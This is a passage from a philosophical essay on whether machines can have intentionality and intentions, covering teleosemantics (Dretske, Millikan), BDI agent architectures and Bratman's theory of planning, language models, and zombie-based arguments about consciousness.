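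Dennett then pointed out that evolutionary biology describes people in much the same way. Richard Dawkins had called living things survival machines for their genes. If being built for the sake of something else makes a system's aboutness merely derived, then human aboutness is derived too, and from genes, which can't think about anything. Dennett accepted this and concluded that nothing has original intentionality. Someone who finds that incredible can argue instead that human thoughts are about things in their own right despite their origin in natural selection, so being built in a workshop can't be enough to show that a robot's states are not.

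The argument is effective against anyone who rules the robot out because somebody made it. It does less damage to Searle, whose objection concerned what a program can do, whoever wrote it. He would have said the same of a program that lightning had burned into a chip. Dennett also acknowledged that the sleeper had a purpose in mind, while natural selection has no mind. A defender of original intentionality can say that human thoughts have it because there was nobody to lend it to them. But then the aboutness must have come from selection itself or from something selection produced, and the defender has to explain how.

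### Dretske, Millikan and the frog

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each offered such an account. Both accounts are teleological theories, which hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Dretske began with natural signs. When a doorbell is wired properly, its ring carries the information that someone has pressed the button. If a short circuit sets it off, the ring does not carry that information, so it is not a natural sign of a visitor and cannot be a false one. The ring can be wrong only because the bell also has the function of indicating visitors, which people gave it. Dretske wanted to know how a state could acquire such a function without anyone assigning it.

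Dretske's answer was that a brain state comes to represent something by acquiring a role in controlling behavior. Suppose that a state in an animal's brain happens to indicate some condition in its surroundings. If learning links the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition, then indicating it becomes the state's function, which the state can fail to perform. According to the abstract of *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a state that is supposed to indicate that it is dark has the content "it's dark".

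Millikan looked at how a representation is used. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between producer and consumer with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call, others respond to it, and their response fixes what the call is about. If a call sends monkeys into the bushes, and hiding there helped their ancestors survive only when an eagle was overhead, then the call is about eagles. It can be about eagles even if nine calls in ten are false alarms, because the tenth explains why monkeys still call and hide. A call with so many false alarms is a poor indicator of eagles, and the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* record cautious warnings of this kind as a standard objection to Dretske.

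A frog shows how the two theories deal with error. It flicks its tongue at small dark things moving across its field of view. If an experimenter tosses it a lead pellet, it snaps at the pellet and swallows it.

An account based on indication starts with the signal that runs from the frog's eye to the parts of its brain that control the tongue. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was an insect, so the signal carried information about insects. Evolution linked the signal to the tongue because it carried that information, which gave it the function of indicating insects. When the pellet sets off the signal, there is no insect, so the signal is wrong. Dretske himself was stricter and reserved beliefs for what an individual has learned. A frog that has learned from stings to leave wasps alone is closer to what he required. One of its internal states now holds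 back its tongue because that state indicates wasps. If a harmless hoverfly triggers the state and the frog doesn't eat it, the frog has mistaken the hoverfly for a wasp.

On Millikan's account, the tongue and the stomach are the signal's consumers. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed. The signal is therefore about food at that spot, and it is false when a lead pellet triggers it.

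Jerry Fodor objected that evolution does not settle which of these descriptions is right. In the ancestral pond, small dark moving things and food were nearly always the same objects, so frogs that snapped at one got the other. If the signal is only about small dark moving things, the frog has made no mistake, because the pellet is one of them. Millikan can reply that being small and dark never nourished a frog. Many others have proposed solutions, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none is convincing. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's way of joining correlation to function fails, though he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory. Dennett responded that when two readings of a function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right.

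These difficulties are serious, but they are no worse for machines than for frogs. If any theory of this kind is correct, Searle was wrong to say that cameras and limbs add nothing. Dretske holds that a state comes to be about something by controlling movement. Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, goes further and derives content from the function of guiding action.

### Whether training gives a network functions

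The fridge robot's hand-written software has functions only in the way the drinks machine does. Engineers decided that one variable would stand for the position of a bottle, and its value can be wrong only because of that decision. Suppose they replace the gripper's software with a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Its connections start out random, so the gripper flails. After each batch of attempts, a training program adjusts the connections to make movements that ended in a successful grasp more likely. After thousands of attempts, the network has an internal state that arises when a bottle is in view and makes the gripper close.

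This comes close to Dretske's account. Training, rather than a programmer, produced the state and linked it to the gripper because it indicated bottles. When a poster of a bottle triggers the state, the robot mistakenly grabs at the paper. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have any when it is first made. Fodor had objected that the theory needs a sharp line between learning, when a state acquires its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be in error. An animal's learning has no such clear end, but engineers often freeze a network's connections on a particular day, so the objection has less force for machines than for the animals Dretske had in mind.

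Millikan's account fits trained networks less closely. Millikan (1989) described two ways of having a proper function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because it is a copy of earlier hearts and exists because they pumped blood. An item can also have a derived proper function, when a device produces it as a means of doing the device's own job. The usual training methods calculate how each connection contributed to the result and adjust it in the direction that should improve the next one, rather than breeding a population of networks and keeping the best. A new setting has therefore not yet achieved anything when the program chooses it. Still, later rounds tend to preserve settings that work, so a state that survives thousands of rounds is there partly because of what it did. Even if this doesn't count as selection, the training program is itself a device for producing networks that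 grasp bottles, so the network's states would have derived proper functions, much as a new memory gets its function from the evolved mechanism that formed it.

One objection is that the function belongs to the engineers, because they chose what counted as success. Dretske did discount functions that people assign as a source of a system's own aboutness. But a guide dog's trainer also decides that stopping at a kerb earns a biscuit, and nobody infers that the dog's perception is about the kerb only in the trainer's mind. The objection has more force against the robot's goals, because the dog wanted biscuits before it met the trainer, while the robot had no goals before the engineers gave it some. Still, whose goal the robot pursues is a separate question from whether its states are about bottles.

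Fodor's problem arises again here in practice. If the training program counted a grasp as successful whenever a pressure sensor in the gripper fired, the robot's state may be about bottles or about anything that presses on the sensor. The engineers can test how the robot treats a rolled-up towel, but the theories disagree about what its behaviour would show about the state's content.

### Language models

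In its main phase of training, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. Any functions its states gain from this seem to concern words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Patrick Butlin had doubted for this reason that the outputs of such models mean anything. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more hopeful about later training. When people rate a model's answers as true or false and developers adjust the model accordingly, its function may come to include describing the world correctly.

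Grindrod is unpersuaded, because a model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction can't by itself connect a model to the world. He also finds it odd that a relatively marginal round of fine-tuning should give a model aboutness when the earlier training produced most of its impressive performance. This second argument is weaker. A device's function doesn't depend on how much work went into it, and the drinks machine acquired a new function when a company in Panama selected it. The later training also isn't always marginal. If developers train a model at length by rewarding it when the software it has repaired runs properly, they are rewarding a working program, and predicting the next word is at most a means to it.

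Another approach is to look for structure inside a model that matches structure in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes one such match. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that, in several language models, the similarities between the internal states produced by colour words match, to a modest degree, the similarities between the colours themselves. Williams warns that such matches are easy to find, because almost any structure matches some other. A match supports representation only if the system uses it and succeeds at a task because of it, as a rat may use a map in its brain to find a short route. It is hard to say what that task would be for a text-only model, other than producing text, whereas a robot finding its way to the fridge has a clear task.

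Some models use their internal maps. A network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered the record, the network's moves changed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues cite this experiment in their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, but caution that a model does not always use the information researchers can decode from it.

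Grindrod proposes looking for aboutness in the model's words rather than in its states. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about Nero, the ant has said nothing. People can talk about Aristotle without having met him because they have joined a practice of using his name that began with people who had. Gareth Evans called these later users consumers of the name, and Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. He reaches the same result from Millikan's theory of language, in which words survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. A word gets its meaning from that history, so whoever produces it doesn't need to have a matching thought. A model trained on a vast record of how people have used a word reproduces it partly because it is useful in this way, which is not true of the ant's trail.

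In their review, Freire and colleagues reply that even if all this is right, it cannot justify crediting language models with mental properties, because Millikan's theory leaves open whether a model connects words to the world intentionally. Millikan would not accept this reason as a general test, since on her view a bee's dance is about nectar even if no bee intends anything by it. But their conclusion stands, and Grindrod had already conceded most of it. He denies that a model with only predictive training meets plausible conditions for mental aboutness, and he claims meaning only for its words. If a model prints "I will book the flight tomorrow", those words can be about a flight just as anyone's are. They would express an intention only if something in the system were also set on booking it.

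## A software agent that commits to plans: intention defined by what it does

A program can print words about a flight, and even have a goal that a flight would serve, without being committed to booking one. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what commitment adds by describing how intentions function in people's lives. Computer scientists took up the theory because they could try to write programs with states that functioned the same way.

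### Bratman's theory

In Bratman's theory, an intention settles what a person will do, resists reconsideration, poses problems about means and rules out incompatible options. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to visit her sister by train on Saturday. She stops weighing the trip against a quiet weekend. When a friend mentions a concert, she does not reconsider, although news of a rail strike would make her do so. She now needs a ticket and someone to feed the cat. When her manager offers her a Saturday shift, she turns it down without comparing the pay with the pleasure of the visit, because she can't do both. Her intention can do all this while the plan is still partial, so on Monday she need not know how she will get to the station.

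Bratman thought people need such states because they have limited time to think. Leaving every decision to the last moment would mean missing the cheap tickets, and people would never act if they kept reopening their decisions. This argument leaves open whether an agent with unlimited time would need intentions. Intentions also let other people, and the woman's own later self, build on what she has decided, so her sister can buy food for two. Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* gives the example of someone who intends to go to the bakery and can therefore already plan on a sandwich for the next day's lunch.

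An intention differs from a strong desire because people can want incompatible things but can't sensibly intend them. People weigh their desires when deciding what to do, and forming an intention normally ends the weighing. If two trains suit a traveler equally well, she doesn't want either one more, but she still has to pick one, and from then on she plans around it.

An intention also differs from a prediction. She may predict that she will be tired on Sunday without intending to be. A person can also intend to do something without predicting that they will. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but isn't sure he will, because he knows he tends to ride on autopilot. Bratman did accept a weaker link between intention and belief, that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it.

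### Intention as choice with commitment

Engineers were already building systems along these lines by the time Bratman's book appeared. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) described a mobile robot whose control system stored its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so that the system could reason about them. But the field lacked an exact statement of when a stored item counts as an intention.

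Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, supplied one. They built intention out of two simpler ideas, choosing an outcome and being committed to it, and they pinned down commitment by stating when an agent may give its choice up. The central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write it in a form close to this, where x is the agent and p the outcome:

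P-GOAL(x, p) = CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "always from now on". In words, the agent has chosen that p should come true later, and it believes p is not true yet. It won't stop choosing p until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. A robot with a persistent goal of getting a parcel to the laboratory can't drop the goal just because something more interesting has turned up.

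An intention to perform an action is then a persistent goal in which the agent is committed to having done the action right after believing that it was about to do it. The clause about belief excludes accidents. In one of Bridewell's examples, Amelia means to give her old coat to charity but can't find it. Her mother has already put it in a box, which Amelia takes to the donation centre without knowing the coat is inside. Amelia has given the coat away, but not intentionally. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a slightly stricter clause, which requires the agent to believe throughout that it is doing the action. This partly meets Anscombe's demand that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, but the definition requires only a belief, however the agent came by it.

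Levesque and colleagues call an agent with a bare persistent goal "fanatically" committed. They therefore allow the goal to depend on a reason, so that the agent can drop the goal once it believes the reason no longer holds. The robot may drop its goal if it learns the laboratory has cancelled the order.

Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that the definitions have some strange results, which Creel and colleagues later tried to fix. For example, a robot that has just rung a doorbell cannot intend to ring it again immediately, because a persistent goal to ring it requires the robot to believe that it hasn't rung it. Creel and colleagues answer that an agent intends an action for the sake of an outcome, and that the outcomes differ when the action is repeated, as when a woodcutter intends the next stroke to cut deeper than the last.

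Worse, the theory can guarantee an outcome even if the agent does nothing. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. So the robot must eventually drop its goal, which it can do only if it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. If it never comes to think success impossible, it must come to believe that it has succeeded. And if its beliefs about this are always correct, the parcel must arrive, even if the robot never leaves the mail room. Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that agents do not put off acting indefinitely. This rules out the absurd case, but it also shows that the original definition left out part of what makes commitment practical.

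### The belief-desire-intention loop

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, rather than defining it in terms of anything simpler. The "BDI" in the title stands for belief, desire and intention. They model each possible world as a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. The agent's beliefs select a set of these trees. Its goals narrow the trees to the branches it wants, and its intentions narrow them further to the branches it has committed to trying.

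This lets them handle side effects. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. In their model she need not intend the pain, because the trees that represent her goals and intentions may include one in which fillings are painless, even though she believes that never happens. The model's treatment of logical truths is less convincing. An agent in it intends every logical truth, including that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow, which is not something people plan.

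In *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995), Rao and Georgeff reduced the running of such an agent to a loop.

1. Read the queue of new events and generate options for responding to them.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the stored intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, perform it.
5. Collect any events that have happened in the meantime.
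6. Drop the goals and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible, and return to step 1.

A hypothetical delivery robot is in an office mail room at 11:40 with two parcels. The laboratory needs one by noon, and the accounts department needs the other by five. The laboratory is four minutes away by the east corridor or eleven by the courtyard. Accounts is ten minutes away in the opposite direction.

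With the two requests in the queue, the robot generates options for which parcel to deliver first and which route to take to the laboratory. Going to accounts first would bring it back to the mail room at noon, too late for the other parcel. It chooses to go to the laboratory first, by the corridor, and to accounts afterwards, and stores both as intentions. It doesn't yet work out which lift to take to accounts. Then it drives off. For the next few passes through the loop, nothing happens that affects its plans, so it performs the next movement each time.

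At 11:42 its camera detects a ladder across the corridor. The robot now believes that it cannot get through, so at step 7 it drops the intention to use the corridor. It keeps the intention to reach the laboratory by noon, because it believes that another route is open. On the next pass, it must therefore work out how to get there without the corridor. The remaining intention also narrows the search, since the robot need not consider going to accounts while somebody moves the ladder, which would make it miss the deadline. It turns back, reaches the mail room at 11:44, crosses the courtyard and delivers the parcel at 11:55. At step 6 it drops the intention it has fulfilled, and the one about accounts becomes first in line.

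A robot without stored intentions might have taken the same route by rescoring every option each second. The two robots would behave differently if accounts rang at 11:50 to say its parcel had become rather urgent. If that raised the score for accounts slightly above the laboratory's, the second robot would turn round in the courtyard. If the laboratory then rang too, it would turn round again. The first robot has settled the order of its deliveries, so it does not reconsider that order when their value changes slightly.

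### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

How stubborn the robot is depends on when it may drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies, which in simplified form say that an agent keeps its intention to bring about p

- until BEL(p), if its commitment is blind;
- until BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(p is still possible), if it is single-minded;
- until BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(p), if it is open-minded.

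Suppose the courtyard door is locked as well. A blindly committed robot still intends to reach the laboratory by noon, even after noon has passed. A single-minded robot gives up once it no longer believes it can get there in time. So does an open-minded robot, since agents in this logic can have only goals they believe achievable. The last two differ when the door is open but the laboratory has cancelled its order. If the cancellation removes the goal, the open-minded robot turns back, while the single-minded robot still delivers the parcel. Rao and Georgeff also find mixtures interesting, such as an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

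Rao and Georgeff add an assumption like Cohen and Levesque's, that an agent eventually gives up every intention. Under blind commitment, the robot may drop its intention only when it believes that it has delivered the parcel. It must therefore eventually believe this, even if both routes stay shut for good. Success is guaranteed only for an agent whose beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that these theorems hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally, and they go on to prove others about agents that perform only the actions they intend.

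### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman's case for intentions rests on the claim that they are useful, and researchers could test that claim on programs. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built a suitable setting, which they described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot acts in a simulated world that changes unpredictably while the robot is thinking, and the experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world.

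In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version. Holes appear and vanish on a grid with obstacles, and the agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it collected. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how often the agent stopped to reconsider. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

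Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and planning a route takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units of time. The cautious agent plans before each step and needs 30. If the hole lasts for 100 units, the cautious agent has spent 18 units replanning unnecessarily. But if the hole vanishes after four units, the bold agent keeps walking for another eight to an empty square, while the cautious agent detects the change within three and can head for another hole.

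So commitment helps when planning takes a long time and the plan is likely to stay good. This is roughly what Bratman's argument predicts, but the results also show a limit that his talk of stability could obscure. When the world changes fast enough, an agent that sticks to its plans does worse. If planning took no time, the bold agent in the example would lose its advantage. However, the experiments measured success on a small grid, and a policy can be useful to a program that has no intentions, so someone can accept every score and still doubt that the bold agent intends to reach the hole.

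### The objection from labels

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained about researchers who name a procedure UNDERSTAND or a data structure GOAL and then credit the program with understanding and goals. He suggested that they call the procedure something like G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. The warning applies to BDI systems too, since naming a list "intentions" doesn't show that the program intends anything.

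A functionalist can accept this and take McDermott's test. If every mental word in the delivery robot's program were replaced with a meaningless code, the robot would still take the courtyard route. An engineer who had never seen the original names could work out which record had been labeled the intention. Deliberation writes that record, which then makes the planner search for routes, rules out the trip to accounts, and disappears on delivery. If the engineer deleted it, the robot would stop heading for the laboratory. A variable called "intention" that no other part of the program reads would fail the test. On the functionalist view, the record counts as an intention because of what it does, whatever it is called.

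This answers McDermott's objection but leaves a harder one, that the record may fill only part of the role of an intention. Bridewell argues that the words of BDI theory have acquired meanings related to the everyday ones but "not nearly as rich". Planning is only one side of intention, and people also expect an intention to direct attention. In his example, a driver who decides to change the radio station becomes absorbed in the buttons and misses a clearly marked exit. The delivery robot may process its camera images the same way whatever it intends. People expect skill too. If a beginner at darts aims at the bullseye and hits it once, then misses twice, she has done what she intended, but many would call the hit luck.

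Each of these features seems possible to engineer, so their absence counts against particular programs rather than machines in general. Some may also not be essential. The driver still intended to take the exit while the radio held her attention, which suggests that intentions usually direct attention but don't have to. The functionalist therefore needs a way to distinguish the essential parts of the role from the usual ones, and the logics do not provide it. Cohen and Levesque offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. A robot can meet the specifications exactly even if the principles leave out something important about people.

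### What the role leaves open

The delivery robot does well on commitment, because it holds to its choice, reconsiders when there is reason to, and fits later plans around that choice. The logics are much less help with representation, because they take belief as given. We can use them to work out what follows if the robot believes that a ladder blocks the corridor, but we need theories like Dretske's and Millikan's to explain how one of its states could be about a ladder at all.

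Defining intention by what it does also leaves open where goals come from. The robot has the goal of delivering the parcel because somebody in the laboratory filled in a form, and an open-minded robot drops the goal when the form is withdrawn. An employee may also get her goals from someone else, but she took the job for reasons of her own, and the robot has no comparable reasons. A defender can reply that the robot still adopts the goal it is given, so the commitment is its own even if the goal is not.

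Anscombe would reject the method itself, because for her no inner record could be what makes crossing the courtyard intentional.

Rao and Georgeff come closest to mentioning consciousness in two of their axioms. An agent that intends something must believe that it intends it, and an agent must be "aware" of every basic action it performs. Awareness here means only believing that the action has taken place, so a program could meet this requirement by keeping a log that its planner consults. Someone who thinks intending requires experience will reply that the axioms describe a state that performs only some of the functions of an intention. The definitions can't refute this, since Rao and Georgeff chose what to put in them. But someone who makes this reply has to explain what experience contributes, and it can't be any of the functions on Bratman's list if the robot's unfelt record already performs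 them.

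## The philosophical zombie: whether intention needs consciousness

The delivery robot performs only some of the functions of a human intention, so a critic can attribute whatever it lacks to the missing functions. A philosophical zombie performs all of them. It is an imaginary being, physically identical to a person but without phenomenal consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling anything.

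Suppose Anna, who plans to visit her sister on Saturday, has a zombie duplicate. The zombie chooses the 9:14 on a railway company's website because the next train arrives after lunch. When the website crashes, the zombie rings the ticket office. It then turns down a Saturday shift and asks a neighbour to feed the cat. If the neighbour asks why it is going away, it says it wants to see its sister. Does the zombie intend to travel?

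A functionalist about intention will say yes.

1. An intention is whatever state plays a certain causal role.
2. The zombie has a state that plays this role.
3. So the zombie has an intention.

Step 2 is true by the description of the zombie, so the argument depends on step 1, which the example can't prove. The example is useful because it isolates consciousness, the only difference between Anna and the zombie.

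### Two claims about consciousness

"Intention needs consciousness" can mean that every intention is itself a conscious state. It can also mean that only a creature capable of consciousness can intend anything, whether or not it is conscious of the intention at the time. People often confuse these claims, but they need different evidence.

While Anna is in dreamless sleep, she still intends to travel on Saturday, so not every intention is conscious. This doesn't settle whether a zombie can intend anything, because Anna will wake up and think about her trip, while the zombie will never have a conscious thought. Experiments in which people act without awareness don't settle it either, since those people are conscious creatures.

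In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity with no consciousness at all could be a moral agent, meaning one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Her argument begins with examples of ordinary action. Drivers press the brake without being aware of every press. In another example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and there is nothing it is like to hold that belief. In a third, Ambre raises her arm. The arm may feel heavy, but Semler thinks the intention to raise it has no feel of its own.

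Semler writes that she only needs to show that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no consciousness. That would refute the claim that every intention is conscious, but it wouldn't establish her own conclusion, because Kaitlyn and Ambre are conscious people whose unfelt states may depend on felt ones. Her survey of theories of belief gives her conclusion more support, since the popular theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal relations, without reference to feeling. But some philosophers think that representation itself depends on experience, and they will say that those theories omit the most important part of belief.

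### Phenomenal intentionality

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that a thought is about something because of what it is like to think it. "Phenomenal intentionality" is their name for aboutness that consists in experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes a weak claim, that some aboutness is phenomenal, from a moderate one, that all other aboutness depends on phenomenal aboutness at least in part. The weak claim is compatible with a zombie having intentions. Most defenders hold the moderate claim, and many support it with an argument about how definite thoughts are.

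1. Anna's intention is definitely about taking a train, and not about taking a collection of undetached train parts.
2. No fact about her brain, behaviour or surroundings makes it about the one rather than the other.
3. Her experience does, because thinking of a train feels different from thinking of undetached train parts.
4. The zombie shares Anna's brain, behaviour and surroundings, but not her experience.
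5. So no state of the zombie is definitely about taking a train, and the zombie does not intend to take one.

The train example adapts one about rabbits from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Whenever a train pulls in, a collection of undetached train parts pulls in too, so nobody could tell from Anna's boarding which of the two she had in mind. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reply that Anna herself can tell. They ask readers to notice that thinking "rabbits have tails" is a different experience from thinking the corresponding thought about rabbit parts. They also point to ambiguous sentences such as "Time flies", which can be a remark about ageing or an order to someone at the insect races. The words sound the same, but hearing them as a remark is a different experience from hearing them as an order. Horgan and Tienson don't think such experiences require words. Someone deep in conversation in a workshop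 can reach for a tool that is out of sight, with an unspoken thought about where it is.

Horgan and Tienson then imagine a creature whose experiences exactly match yours throughout its life, but which may be a brain in a vat. They argue that if you think a picture is hanging crooked behind you, so does the creature. This creature is the zombie's opposite, because it has a person's experience and perhaps no body. If they are right, experience is sufficient for aboutness, but something else might be sufficient too, so steps 2 and 3 are needed to exclude the zombie. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that experience is sufficient, because they think nobody has shown that experiences and contents vary together in the way the argument needs.

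A critic of step 3 can agree that the two thoughts feel different but argue that they feel different because they are already about different things. Brie Gertler raised this objection to a related argument by Charles Siewert. Step 2 also raises a problem. If Anna's thought is definite and all the physical facts together leave it indefinite, then something non-physical must make it definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument therefore leads to dualism, although the theory it is meant to support does not. A physicalist has to reject step 1 or step 2. Rejecting step 1 would mean saying, as Dennett does about the frog, that there is no further fact about which reading is right. Anna and the zombie would then be in the same position.

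Uriah Kriegel has another argument, which suits intentions well because what people intend usually does not exist yet. He finds three plausible claims that cannot all be true: that people can represent what does not exist, that nobody can stand in a relation to what does not exist, and that representing something is standing in a relation to it. He rejects the third. Representing Saturday's trip is then a feature of Anna, not a relation between her and the trip, and Kriegel proposes that this feature is an experience. A functionalist can agree that it is a feature of Anna but say that it is the role of a state inside her, which is not a relation to the trip either. The zombie has a state with the same role.

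Kriegel's account of unconscious states may still allow the zombie's states to be about something. He holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, where the interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about experience and everything else relevant. This interpreter might well ascribe to the zombie a state about the 9:14. The zombie's aboutness would then derive from a possible interpreter's experience, somewhat as a fuel gauge's derives from its users. The dispute would be over whether derived aboutness is enough for intending.

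Angela Mendelovici takes a stricter view, that only conscious experiences are really about anything. Kriegel (2013) finds it very plausible that Brentano thought so too. On this view the zombie's states are not about anything, but Anna's standing plan is not strictly about anything either while she is asleep or busy at work. At most she is disposed to have conscious thoughts about the trip. Her intention therefore has no more content than the zombie's for most of the week.

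The moderate claim, as usually stated, also doesn't rule out zombies whose states are about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim covers all actual states with aboutness but leaves room for merely possible ones that have nothing to do with consciousness, and zombies are merely possible at best. To exclude such zombies, a defender has to say that nothing could be about anything without experience. The philosopher Woodward comes close when he writes that causal relations on their own cannot give aboutness to the things they connect. A functionalist will ask why experience can. Horgan and Tienson admit they have no explanation. They consider it part of the hard problem of consciousness why a state grounded in a brain process should be directed, by its nature, at one thing and not another.

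### Searle's connection principle

Searle wanted to count the sleeping Anna's intention as mental without counting every unconscious process in her brain as mental. His connection principle is that an unconscious state is mental only if it is a disposition to have conscious states, though he sometimes wrote that the state must be accessible to consciousness. The first three steps below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his argument, and the last two apply it to the zombie.

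1. Every state with aboutness presents its object in some particular way.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, do this.
3. So every state with aboutness is conscious or is a disposition to have conscious states.
4. The zombie has no states of either kind.
5. So none of its states is about anything, and it intends nothing.

Searle called the way a mental state presents its object its "aspectual shape". Suppose Anna intends to catch the 9:14, which is going to break down near Doncaster. She does not intend to catch the train that will break down, although it is the same train. Searle thought that no unconscious fact about neurons or functions could determine such a difference.

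But the difference affects what Anna does. She goes on packing until she hears that the 9:14 will break down, and then she changes her booking. The zombie does exactly the same, so its state is also sensitive to how someone describes the train. Searle can object that a real presentation requires someone who experiences it. But then step 1 already assumes consciousness, and nobody who believes in unconscious aboutness has a reason to accept it. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of aspectual shape tacitly assumes consciousness. His objection looks sound to anyone who does not already share Searle's view.

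The principle also has trouble with human cases. Christopher Peacocke discussed states that produce the right conscious thoughts without the right behaviour. A man may sincerely think non-sexist thoughts but regularly treat women worse than men, and observers would say that he has sexist beliefs. Similarly, someone may often think "I'll visit my sister" but never look up a train. Such cases show that a disposition to conscious thought is not sufficient for intention, though they don't show that it is unnecessary. The man lacks a state with the right causal role, which the zombie has.

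### Baker's first-person argument

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981) that machines lack what people express with the word "I". *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) restates her argument and strengthens its third step, because Baker meant that machines could never act, whatever engineers achieve.

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
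3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

Step 2 relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account, in which intending to do something is a disposition to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Similarly, if Anna has lost her memory and reads in a diary that Anna is to catch the 9:14, she may agree that Anna should go, but she will not leave for the station until she realises that she is Anna. Baker supported step 3 by arguing that a computer only transforms its input by rules, and that no amount of third-person information compels a shift to first-person knowledge.

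Berkich answers step 2 with Davidson's early account, in which the agent acts because of a favourable attitude and a belief. The belief must be about the agent, but the agent need not think of itself as "I". It only has to believe that a movement by a particular thing, which is in fact itself, will have a particular result. A robot could represent itself in this way without being self-conscious.

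Berkich argues against step 3 with the example of a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. Baker treats every machine like this car, with a programmer cutting the notches. But a machine with sensors and a way of learning is more like a car that cuts new notches when it meets an obstacle. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their larger goals, and the rovers mapped the ground and worked out their own routes. Berkich counts this as the crudest sort of intention-formation, but he does not claim that it gave the rovers a first-person perspective.

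Berkich's example of a caveman called Thog is weaker. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it, a sabre-toothed tiger would eat him. But Castañeda's account requires only a disposition to think this, which Thog could have while running. Davidson's early account also fits Thog better than it fits Anna on Monday, since it does not cover intentions for the future. Berkich's better evidence is Baker's later work, in which she allowed that animals and infants have a rudimentary first-person perspective. A dog that wants its bone digs where it buried it, reasoning from its own place in the world with no concept of itself. If that is enough for a simple kind of agency, step 2 requires too much, at least for intentions as simple as the dog's.

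Baker's argument is about machines, and little of it concerns feeling. Once the zombie with amnesia works out that it is the person in the diary, it too sets off for the station. If this is all that a first-person perspective involves, the zombie has one. If the perspective also has to be felt, the Oedipus example no longer supports step 2, because it shows only that "I" plays a special role in thought and action. Semler notes that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever even argue that action does not need first-person states.

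### Practical knowledge

Anna can say that she is booking a ticket without watching her hands to find out. Anscombe thought that people have this "knowledge without observation" of whatever they do intentionally. Someone might use Anscombe's idea to argue that the zombie has no intentions.

1. Someone does a thing intentionally only if she knows without observation that she is doing it.
2. Only a being with experience can have this knowledge.
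3. The zombie has no experience.
4. So the zombie does nothing intentionally.

Step 1 is Anscombe's. Step 2 goes beyond her definition, and her explanation of "without observation" weakens one defense of it. She compared this knowledge to knowing the position of one's limbs. A person normally knows that her knee is bent without inferring it from a tingle in the knee. If the knowledge does not rest on sensations, removing them does not remove its basis.

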